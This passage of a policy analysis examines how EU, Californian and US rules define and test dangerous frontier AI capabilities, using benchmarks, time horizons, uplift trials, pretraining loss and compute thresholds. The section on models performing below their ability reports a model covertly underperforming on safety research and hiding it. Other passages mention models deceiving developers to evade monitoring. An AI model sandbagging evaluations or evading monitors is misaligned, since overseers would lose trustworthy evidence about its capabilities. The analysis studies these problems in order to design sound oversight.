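But a model can be dangerous without matching the most advanced models. Suppose that testers score models on a scale where 100 means serious help with a biological weapon. In year one the best model scores 100 and meets the definition in Article 3(64). By year three the best model scores 160, and a new company releases one that scores 120. The new model is more dangerous than the one that qualified in year one, but it doesn't meet the definition because it doesn't match the most advanced models. In the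 EU, the compute presumption or a Commission decision might still bring it under the rules, but a law that copied only Article 3(64) would not cover it. The same definition would also cover the most advanced models even if they were harmless.

### The American test of cyber capability

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives the decision to the director of the NSA, an intelligence agency, after consultation with other officials. It covers only "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not be covered.

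Officials had until August 1 to set the threshold and design the voluntary framework. On August 4 the White House went through the framework with a group of AI companies, and Forlini (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), people briefed on the meetings said the framework defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. They said it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

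If those accounts are right, the framework's definition differs from the order's. "State-of-the-art" is a relative term like the EU's. "National security risk" could include biology as well as hacking, or it could be a looser name for the same cyber test. "Closed-source" means that the developer doesn't let people download the model, which is unrelated to the model's capabilities. The framework would therefore cover a model kept on its developer's servers but not an identical one that anybody could download.

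The exclusion leaves out some very capable Chinese models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen. A policy adviser quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them, because it depends on developers who want to cooperate with Washington. That is a fair defense for excluding Chinese models, but it doesn't explain leaving out American open models, whose developers might well have cooperated. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) found that companies working with open models didn't know whether they could submit one, and that some feared customers would prefer closed models with apparent government approval. The exemption also seems odd because the review is meant to examine models before release, and open models can't be recalled afterward.

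Attempts to obtain the framework's text have had little success. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act, and in September the government gave it 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, wrote that the framework had been only "very partly" revealed. The administration later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

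Outsiders have had to supply their own definitions. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* defines covered models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This is nearly the same as the EU's definition, but nobody outside the process knows whether the NSA would agree with it.

### California's conduct and harm threshold

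SB 53 picks out frontier models by training compute (above 10^26 operations) and then uses "catastrophic risk" to decide what their developers must look for. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* (2025) sets out the definition. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that developing, storing, using or deploying the model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

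- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

This definition combines an enumerated list of three kinds of conduct with numbers that set a minimum outcome, and the phrase "foreseeable and material risk" lets it apply before anyone gets hurt. California's legislators defined the harm themselves but left the capability criterion to each company. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework that describes the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk".

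Each element excludes some cases. If a model acting alone stole $2 million from each of 600 companies over a year, the total would be $1.2 billion, but a lawyer could argue that no single incident came near the threshold. The wording about human oversight matters even more, because the cyberattack entry doesn't cover an attack in which a criminal uses a model as an expert assistant and directs every step, however much damage results. The American order is about hacking ability, whether or not a human directs the model.

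An earlier version of the bill had a separate term, "dangerous capabilities". According to the committee, amendments meant to answer the bill's opponents merged that term into "catastrophic risk". The amendments also dropped independent audits, raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered. The state's Department of Technology now makes annual recommendations on scope to the legislature instead.

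The merger probably did more than simplify the text, though the committee's summary doesn't explain what changed. A separate definition of dangerous capabilities lets a legislature attach a duty to the ability itself. Once the ability is part of the risk definition, it counts only if it could plausibly lead to harm on the required scale. Suppose a developer finds that its model gives expert-level help in making a nerve agent, but reasonably concludes that any attack would injure about thirty people. The capability is dangerous in the ordinary sense, but it would not meet the legal definition of a catastrophic risk.

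The amendments also added exclusions to the definition, including one for risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form. This is a rough test of uplift. The public source must be "other than a foundation model", so a developer can't excuse its own model by pointing out that a competitor's would have given the same answer. Drafters elsewhere could usefully copy that phrase, because without it the first company to release a dangerous capability would in effect exempt all the others.

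### How the criterion becomes a list

The EU's definition names no particular capability, but a company that wants to assess its model has to test for something. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show how they meet their duties under the Act, supplies the missing names. It specifies four systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents
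- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Signatories must always assess these four risks, but they must also search for other systemic risks that their model could pose, starting from broad categories in the Act such as public health, public security and fundamental rights. Maldonado therefore isn't quite right to describe the code as narrowing systemic risk to the four. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the think tank CSIS compared the code with six American state bills and two voluntary frameworks, and found that the EU's regime covers more kinds of risk and harm than any current state law.

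In practice, a capability criterion seems to become a list of capabilities as soon as somebody has to apply it. The EU started from a definition that names no capabilities and ended with a short list and a duty to look beyond it. California lists three kinds of conduct, and the American order lists a single item. CSIS found considerable agreement about what belongs on such lists. Every American bill it examined covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes committed with little human control, and most also cover loss of control.

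Even so, this list suits general-purpose models much better than a list of uses would. An entry such as "cyberattacks" covers attacks on power stations, ransomware and the theft of medical records, whether through a chatbot or an agent, and whatever the company says its product is for. A list of forbidden uses would need separate entries for many of these. The capability entry also shows the developer what to check before release. Because each entry is broad, the list needs few of them and should need amending less often.

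A broad entry such as "cyberattacks" specifies a kind of ability but not how much of it, and even a model that writes a convincing phishing email has some. Each entry therefore needs a level as well as a name. The American order uses a secret benchmark to set the level. SB 53 uses deaths and dollars of damage, which are easy to state but hard to derive from a test result. The EU code has signatories set their own risk tiers and decide which are acceptable. California and the EU thus both rely on developers to set the most important threshold, although both require them to put it in writing.

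The EU's requirement that developers search for further risks has a similar weakness. Developers know their models best, but a company that finds a new systemic risk creates more work for itself, so it has some reason not to look very hard. The requirement is still worth having because it gives regulators a reason to question a company that reports finding nothing, which a closed list would not. They can ask how the company looked and compare its answer with what competitors found in similar models.

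### The case against defining a ban by its outcome

Some campaigners want an international ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Some of their proposals would ban anything AI companies develop that could lead to human extinction. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a ban defined by its final outcome can't take effect until that outcome has happened, and after extinction nobody would be left to enforce it. The post recommends that the law instead name precursors, the capabilities that would make the catastrophe possible. It mentions autonomous replication, acquiring resources at scale and systematic deception, but only as illustrations.

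Other fields already impose liability without intent. Under European data protection law, regulators can fine a company for poor security even if nobody intended a breach. Under American export law, supplying restricted software without a license is an offense whatever the supplier meant to do. The lawyer wrote that vague definitions are tolerable in ordinary criminal law because society survives a court's mistake about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter. Companies would treat a vague AGI ban as they treat tax law, staying within its letter while avoiding perhaps 80 percent of what it was meant to achieve.

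Taken literally, the timing argument is overstated. A law can forbid creating a risk of some outcome, as the campaigners' definition does with the word "could". SB 53 defines catastrophic risk partly by the number of dead and injured, yet it requires developers to publish their assessments before any such harm occurs. The ban on emotion recognition at work in Article 5 of the AI Act has no harm test and applies to selling such a system as well as using it, so the post is wrong to claim that the Article 5 bans apply only once a system is deployed and its harm is measurable.

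The argument works better as a point about proof. To enforce a ban on anything that "could lead to human extinction", a regulator would have to convince a court that a particular unreleased model might end humanity. The developer would bring experts who disagreed, and nobody could settle the question by experiment. If the regulator only had to show that the model copied itself to another company's servers during a test, it could at least point to something that had happened.

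SB 53's incident reporting requirement does have the timing problem. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but the definition covers stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control only if they result in death or bodily injury. According to the committee's analysis, amendments narrowed certain categories to incidents that actually result in harm. If thieves copied a frontier model but hadn't yet used it, the entry on stolen weights wouldn't require a report, although that is when a warning would be most useful. By contrast, a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count before anyone gets hurt, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

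But naming precursors is harder than the post suggests. Its model is nuclear arms control, with figures such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers. The quantities of material help international inspectors decide how closely to watch a stockpile, and the missile figures come from an export control arrangement, so most of these aren't bans. More importantly, every laboratory can measure in kilograms, but there is no comparable unit for "systematic deception", and two testing teams could easily disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold. The post shows why a law should name precursors, but not that anyone can yet define these particular precursors precisely.

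Named precursors can also miss new dangers. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which had reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. CSIS describes this as a capability threshold that existing voluntary frameworks "were not designed to anticipate". But most lists already included cyberattacks by then, so a law that named them would have had the right entry. The surprise seems to have been how soon the ability arrived and how strong it was. A closed list would handle a new kind of danger less well, because officials would have no entry to apply until the legislature added one.

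How much this matters depends on what the law does to a model that meets the definition. If the law can stop a release, as a ban would, the case for named precursors is strong, because vague wording would invite years of litigation and might also stop harmless models. Missing a new danger does less harm if a regulator can add entries quickly. For duties to investigate and report, a wrong open definition does less damage, because a company that searches for a nonexistent risk only wastes some effort. The EU code roughly follows this approach, naming the risks that everyone must assess and leaving the rest to an open-ended search.

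### Whether a secret threshold can give fair notice

The first defense of the American framework is that it hardly needs to give fair notice, because participation is voluntary. The order bars using the framework to create a mandatory license, and a developer that ignores the process breaks no law.

Designation is different because, as Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out, developers can't opt out of the NSA's assessment. They may never learn the result, because the order lets officials share assessments only "as appropriate". The order doesn't explain how the NSA would test an unreleased model that its developer declined to hand over, but the agency could presumably test a released one like any other customer. The law firm Wilson Sonsini considers a designated model "a strong candidate" for export controls, which are compulsory. The government had already used such controls against Anthropic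 that June. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The Center for American Progress argues that after these events the framework was voluntary in name only.

Developers can ask whether a model under development is covered, which gives them some notice. But the answer applies only to that model, so the company still doesn't know the threshold for its next one. Wilson Sonsini notes that the order sets no deadline for a reply. Officials also reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, by which time a developer has spent most of the model's budget.

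De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, says that a developer should be able to predict, before training finishes, whether its model will face review. A pure capability criterion may not make this possible, because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. But if the government published which capabilities concerned it and roughly what level of each would trigger review, developers could test early versions themselves and make a reasonable guess.

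Governments have good reasons to keep some of this secret. A developer that knew the exact questions could train its model to do badly on them, and publishing a test of hacking skill might reveal which weaknesses the government already knows about. De Mooy proposes that officials publish the categories of capability, the standard of evidence, the decision process and a screen based on compute or capability, but keep the tests themselves classified. Export controls have long combined published technical limits with classified assessment methods.

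This seems right, because the arguments for secrecy apply to the test questions but barely to the categories. An enemy would probably learn little from a definition of "state-of-the-art". The order didn't require this much secrecy either. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the order classifies the benchmarking process and the threshold but doesn't require the same for the voluntary framework.

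The present arrangement also gives some companies more notice than others. Nolan's source said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies are the ones that have read the rules. A large laboratory can plan its next model around what it heard in August, while a start-up with a similar model has to rely on leaks.

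De Mooy also wants developers to receive a written explanation after a decision and a right to appeal, because nobody can challenge a decision they don't understand. The order creates no rights that a developer could enforce in court. A developer under SB 53 may be unsure what "expert-level assistance" means, but it can read the statute, get legal advice and argue its interpretation before a judge. If Congress attaches penalties to being a covered frontier model, it will need to publish at least the wording of the criterion.

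## Testing whether a model has the capability

To find out whether a model meets a criterion set by lawmakers, a regulator has to name a threat, choose something to measure, set a pass mark, run the test, and decide what to do with an uncertain result. The law treats a model that reaches the pass mark as having the capability, so developers will usually want their models to score below it.

### From a threat to a test

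"Biological weapons" works as an entry in a statute, but nobody can test a model for it directly. Testers start with threat modeling, which means asking specialists who might attempt an attack, how it would unfold and which step defeats most people who try. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from an association of AI developers, describes the kinds of assessment that can follow:

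- A relative capability assessment compares a new model's scores with those of an earlier model that the developer already considers safe enough.
- A bottleneck assessment tests the skill that experts think holds attackers back, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work.
- A threat simulation has people carry out a harmless imitation of much of the attack, some with the model's help and some without.

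Methods further down this list generally produce stronger evidence but cost more. Automated tests run quickly, while a simulation needs recruits, supervisors and perhaps a laboratory. Developers can often use a relative assessment to clear a model that is well behind the frontier, and save the expensive methods for models whose capabilities remain in doubt. A statute could adopt the same order. It should also require testers to state their assumptions, because a bottleneck assessment is worth little if the experts chose the wrong bottleneck.

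### Benchmarks merged into an index

Most benchmarks stop being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. The research group Epoch AI deals with this by merging many of them into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its statistical method gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *s*, and looks for the values that best reproduce the actual scores:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

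A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. Because the benchmarks overlap, Epoch can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. In November 2026, Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.2 a capability score of 174, five points above the previous best.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast over two years as it had over the two years before. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, models would reach a pass mark set 20 points above today's best score in about 17 months.

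Each score also has a margin of error. Epoch gave Gemini 3 Pro 154, with a range from about 151.5 to 158.4. If the threshold were 155, the model would be below it by the central estimate but above it by the upper end of the range. The law should state which figure counts, because using the lower end favors the developer when the result is uncertain, while using the upper end favors the public.

Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* that benchmark scores can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another. This is a serious problem for forecasting progress but a smaller one for legislation, because a legal threshold only requires the ranking to be right. It is harder to determine which score corresponds to danger. Epoch AI wanted more benchmarks from outside programming and mathematics in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, and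 a high score in those subjects doesn't establish that a model can help with a pathogen. The index is therefore better evidence that a weak model lacks a dangerous capability than that a strong model has one.

### How long a task a model can complete

The nonprofit evaluator METR measures a model's "50 percent time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. In the original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of mostly software tasks and then gave models the same tasks. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that would take a skilled person two hours, and usually more often at shorter ones. The model itself may take more or less than two hours.

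METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), reports that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and is now doubling about every 3.6 months.

Legislators might like this measure because hours are easy to understand. A law could cover any model able to do half of the hacking jobs that take an expert a week. But the estimates are imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) discusses an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent range of 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes the data and finds that the doubling time barely changes, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor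 of 2.3 in either direction. This is reassuring about the trend, but a legal threshold would depend on the length of a model's horizon, which is still uncertain.

Some tenfold increases in time horizon are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. The AIs found 30-minute tasks hardly more difficult than 2-minute ones, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

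The 50 percent success rate is also a choice, and it may be the wrong one for assessing criminal use. Suppose a model breaks into one kind of system on only 5 percent of attempts. If the attempts are independent and a criminal can make 100 of them unnoticed, the chance of at least one success is over 99 percent. Reliability matters much more when a single failure would expose the attacker.

METR also finds that capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind its original calculation took people eight hours or less, so they no longer separate the best models well. Measuring longer tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and easily cost over $1 million. If horizons keep doubling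 every 3.6 months, they will grow about tenfold in a year, to roughly 270 hours. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks of that length would take about 27,000 hours and cost more than $8 million at the same hourly rate.

Work without a checkable answer is even harder to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, although they rated the newest models well above those of a year earlier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates with data on real work inside two companies. At 80 percent success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. A regulator shouldn't read a long horizon as the ability to do any job of that length. Hacking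 may be closer to the benchmark than most office work is, though, because an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked.

### Trials with people

Uplift is usually what matters legally, and the direct way to measure it is a trial with people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. One group could use AI models from mid-2025 and the other had only the internet. Both attempted tasks that together modeled a procedure for producing a virus from its genetic material.

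Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed the core tasks, which is not a significant difference. With so few finishers, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. When the researchers pooled the individual tasks, their best estimate was that AI help made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models may not have helped at all, or may have more than doubled the success rate.

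The result is good evidence that those models didn't turn most beginners into competent virologists. It is much weaker evidence about trained biologists, and no direct evidence about the stronger models of December 2026. If a law required such a trial before every release, the next model would often arrive before the trial finished. Trials are probably more useful for checking the cheaper tests. If novices keep failing with models that score highly on biology benchmarks, regulators have a reason to raise the pass marks on those benchmarks.

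### Pretraining loss

Developers train a large language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, it practices tasks such as coding and gets rewards for good results. Pretraining loss measures how well the first stage went, and lower is better. It is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a 40 percent chance would have a loss of about 0.92, and at 50 percent the loss would be about 0.69.

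*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), proposes loss as a shared measure for safety standards. Developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross one until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.7, but says he doesn't know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). The main attraction of loss for a regulator is that nobody has to name the threat first, and a developer can measure loss during pretraining.

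Pretraining loss can also fall quickly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that loss in OpenAI's figures for 13 models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A limit set 0.15 below the current best loss would be almost seven years away at the old rate and about one year away at the new one.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. The first is that loss misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures, with capability scored on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index:

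| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through.

The second drawback is that a developer could easily game the measure by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post. The third is that a cap on pretraining alone would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that behave in unintended ways. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

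Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. A law could therefore cover a model because its loss is low, but should never exempt one just because its loss is high. He would add a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

Loss also needs a common unit before a law can use it. Suppose two companies' models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 130. If one company's software splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other's into 200, the loss per token is 1.0 for the first and 0.65 for the second. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any fixed limit. Measuring loss per character on a shared text would remove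 this distortion, though the text would have to be one that no developer had trained on.

### What a flagged result is worth

Suppose a regulator tests 200 models, of which 10 are dangerous, and the test correctly classifies 90 percent of the dangerous models and 90 percent of the safe ones.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 19 | 171 | 190 |
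| Total | 28 | 172 | 200 |

The test flags nine of the ten dangerous models, but only 9 of the 28 models it flags, about a third, are dangerous. There are so many more harmless models than dangerous ones that a small error rate among the harmless ones produces most of the flags.

If a statute fined every flagged developer, about two thirds of the fines would be mistakes. A court couldn't find that a model was more likely than not to be dangerous on the flag alone. A temporary hold on release is easier to justify. Holding all 28 flagged models makes sense if releasing a dangerous one would do more than about 2.1 times as much damage (19 divided by 9) as holding back a harmless one, and for a biological weapon the ratio could be far higher. A first flag can therefore reasonably trigger more testing, tighter security or a short delay, but penalties should require better evidence.

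A second test of the same accuracy would leave about ten flagged models, eight of them dangerous, if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. They probably wouldn't be independent if the two benchmarks used similar questions. The second test would also miss about one more dangerous model. Screening out obviously weak models first would help more. If the regulator tested only 20 models, including all ten dangerous ones, nine of the ten flagged models would be dangerous.

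A cleared model isn't certain to be safe either, since one of the 172 is dangerous. The law should let officials retest a cleared model when new evidence appears, and shouldn't give its developer permanent immunity. All of this assumes a known error rate, but nobody really knows the error rate of tests for help with mass-casualty weapons, because nobody can run a real attack to check the results.

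### Models that perform below their ability

A high score shows that a model can do a task, but a low score may only show that it didn't. The tester may have used poor prompts or too few tools, or the model may have refused the questions. A model may also underperform without visibly refusing. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10 percent of graded coding items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16 percent when matched work was presented as capabilities research, and that the model didn't disclose the difference.

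If five of the ten dangerous models in the earlier example of 200 perform below their ability and look harmless, the test catches only four or five of the ten, and the share of dangerous models among those it clears rises from about 0.6 percent to about 3 percent. A more accurate set of questions wouldn't help detect the five that underperform.

A legal test therefore shouldn't treat a low score as conclusive. It can require developers to try seriously to draw out the ability, including with a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and to record how they tried. According to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR used AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance and judged such underperformance unlikely. OpenAI's answers to a checklist also made METR more confident in its measurements. An outsider who could only type questions into the finished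 product couldn't have made these checks.

### Who should run the tests

Developers can test most cheaply, since they have the model, the computers and the staff, but they also lose money if a result delays a release. The Frontier Model Forum recommends some separation between the people who build a model and the people who assess it, which helps, but both groups still work for the same company.

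Outside evaluators have less reason to be lenient, but they depend on what the company lets them see and publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to data on training, internal models' scores and staff interviews. It then redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, but wanted Congress to obtain the full version.

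A statute could therefore require that the regulator receive the complete report and that the public version disclose what kinds of evidence are missing. Kaplan supports placing outside auditors inside the laboratories, where they could check measurements on models that other outsiders can't access. Governments can also test models themselves, as the United States does with its classified cyber benchmark, but they need specialists whom AI companies are also trying to hire.

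Developers should probably pay for the tests, since they profit from the release and testing is part of the cost of releasing a model safely. But if the company also chooses the evaluator, the evaluator has a reason to be lenient to win repeat business. A regulator could instead collect a fee and assign the evaluator itself. The fee should depend on how far up the sequence of tests a model has to go, so that a small company with a plainly weak model pays for a few hours of automated benchmarks and not for a laboratory trial with 153 people.

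## Using training compute as a stand-in for capability

A regulator that can't test every model has to choose which ones to test before it has any results. Most frontier AI laws base that choice on training compute, because a developer can calculate it in advance and an inspector can check it easily.

Training compute can be estimated without examining the model or agreeing on what it can do. For an ordinary language model, engineers multiply three numbers: the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers it consists of), the tokens it trains on, and six, which is roughly how many operations each parameter needs per token. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^25 operations. The company has to settle both figures before it books the chips, so its lawyers can know months ahead whether the model will cross a threshold. An inspector can get a similar figure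 from the hardware. If 50,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, run at 40 percent of full speed for 60 days, they perform about 10^26 operations.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a law triggered by dangerous abilities gives developers a reason not to look for them. A compute threshold doesn't create this incentive, because testing a model less doesn't reduce the number of operations used to train it.

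SB 53 requires California's technology department to review the law's definitions each year. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the review should favor definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Compute is simple and predictable, and it is easy to check with the data center's records, but outsiders without those records have to estimate it. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high.

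### How 10^26 spread from law to law

The figure comes from Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023, when no model on the market had reached it. According to Maldonado, the first to do so was Grok 3 in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order.

California's legislature reused the number in SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act*, a 2024 bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that most supporters defended it as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4, and that no research shows models becoming especially dangerous at that point. A later version of the bill also required the compute to cost at least $100 million. As compute gets cheaper, a fixed number of operations gradually covers ordinary models, but $100 million buys more operations every year, so the two conditions together would have kept the category small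 for longer. The bill would also have let a state agency replace the definition by regulation.

SB 53 kept the 10^26 threshold but has neither the cost condition nor the agency power. New York's RAISE Act started with a similar compute threshold, a $100 million cost floor and a clause on models derived from larger ones, but Maldonado reports that amendments in March 2026 replaced these with California's wording. Illinois's SB 315 and a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, also match California's wording.

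Because the three states use the same threshold, a developer can do one calculation for all of them, but only if they count operations the same way. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several questions that a compute threshold leaves open. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, and a law has to specify whether the repeated work counts twice. Developers also use existing models to generate training data for new ones. If a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations for training and 3 × 10^25 to generate the data, its model is above 10^26 in a state that counts both and below it in a state that counts only training. SB 53's definition mentions neither failed runs nor generated data.

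### The EU's presumption at 10^25

Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10^25 threshold or learning that it will. In the notification, it can argue against the presumption that its model has high-impact capabilities, and the Commission can accept or reject its arguments. It is sensible that the developer has to make the case, because it has the test results. As the best models improve, the developer of an average model at 10^25 should find it easier to rebut the presumption.

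Article 51(3) lets the Commission change the threshold by delegated act, but Parliament and the Council can object, as they can to changes to the high-risk list. California's Department of Technology is due to make its first recommendations to the legislature by January 1, 2027.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Legal effect | presumption | definition |
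| Weak model above it | developer can argue for release from the duties | remains a frontier model |
| Strong model below it | Commission can designate it | isn't a frontier model |
| Who changes the number | the Commission | the legislature |

The EU's version is clearly better on coverage because officials can correct mistakes in both directions. But it needs a regulator with enough staff to read and judge the arguments, and a state without one may prefer California's simpler rule.

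### Too many models and some of the wrong ones

According to Maldonado, Epoch AI projected roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Maldonado objects that a threshold meant for a handful of systems will soon cover a couple hundred. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above the EU's lower threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that a regulator would have to either handle a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

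Kaplan's disclosure suggests that training compute can understate a model's capability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan attributes this to better training methods (algorithmic progress), which he says have driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years.

Epoch AI projected how many models would cross a compute threshold, but didn't say that all of them would be strong. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford a training run of 10^26 operations, and some of them will produce a mediocre model. A company with better methods can build a stronger model with fewer operations. A compute threshold can therefore include weak models and miss strong ones at the same time. Raising it excludes more weak models but misses more strong ones, and lowering it does the reverse.

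The projected counts are uncertain because they depend on assumptions about chip prices, the length of training runs and how developers divide compute among their models. If outsiders have overestimated the compute other companies used, as they did with Anthropic, fewer models will cross the threshold than projected. But Epoch AI warns that its projections probably miss some models, since people are less likely to document models that are well behind the frontier.

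Over-inclusion matters more when a law imposes heavier duties. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, so the developer of a harmless model mostly loses time to paperwork. According to the California Assembly's analysis, a developer that crosses the compute threshold but not the $500 million revenue threshold only has to publish a high-level transparency report. If the law could delay a release, covering 200 models would be a much more serious problem.

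### Which Claude models fall outside SB 53

Under SB 53, a developer counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If a model takes 8 × 10^25 operations to pretrain and 1.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 9.5 × 10^25, which is below the 10^26 threshold for a frontier model. If the developer adds another 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning a few months later, the total reaches 1.05 × 10^26 and the updated model is a frontier model.

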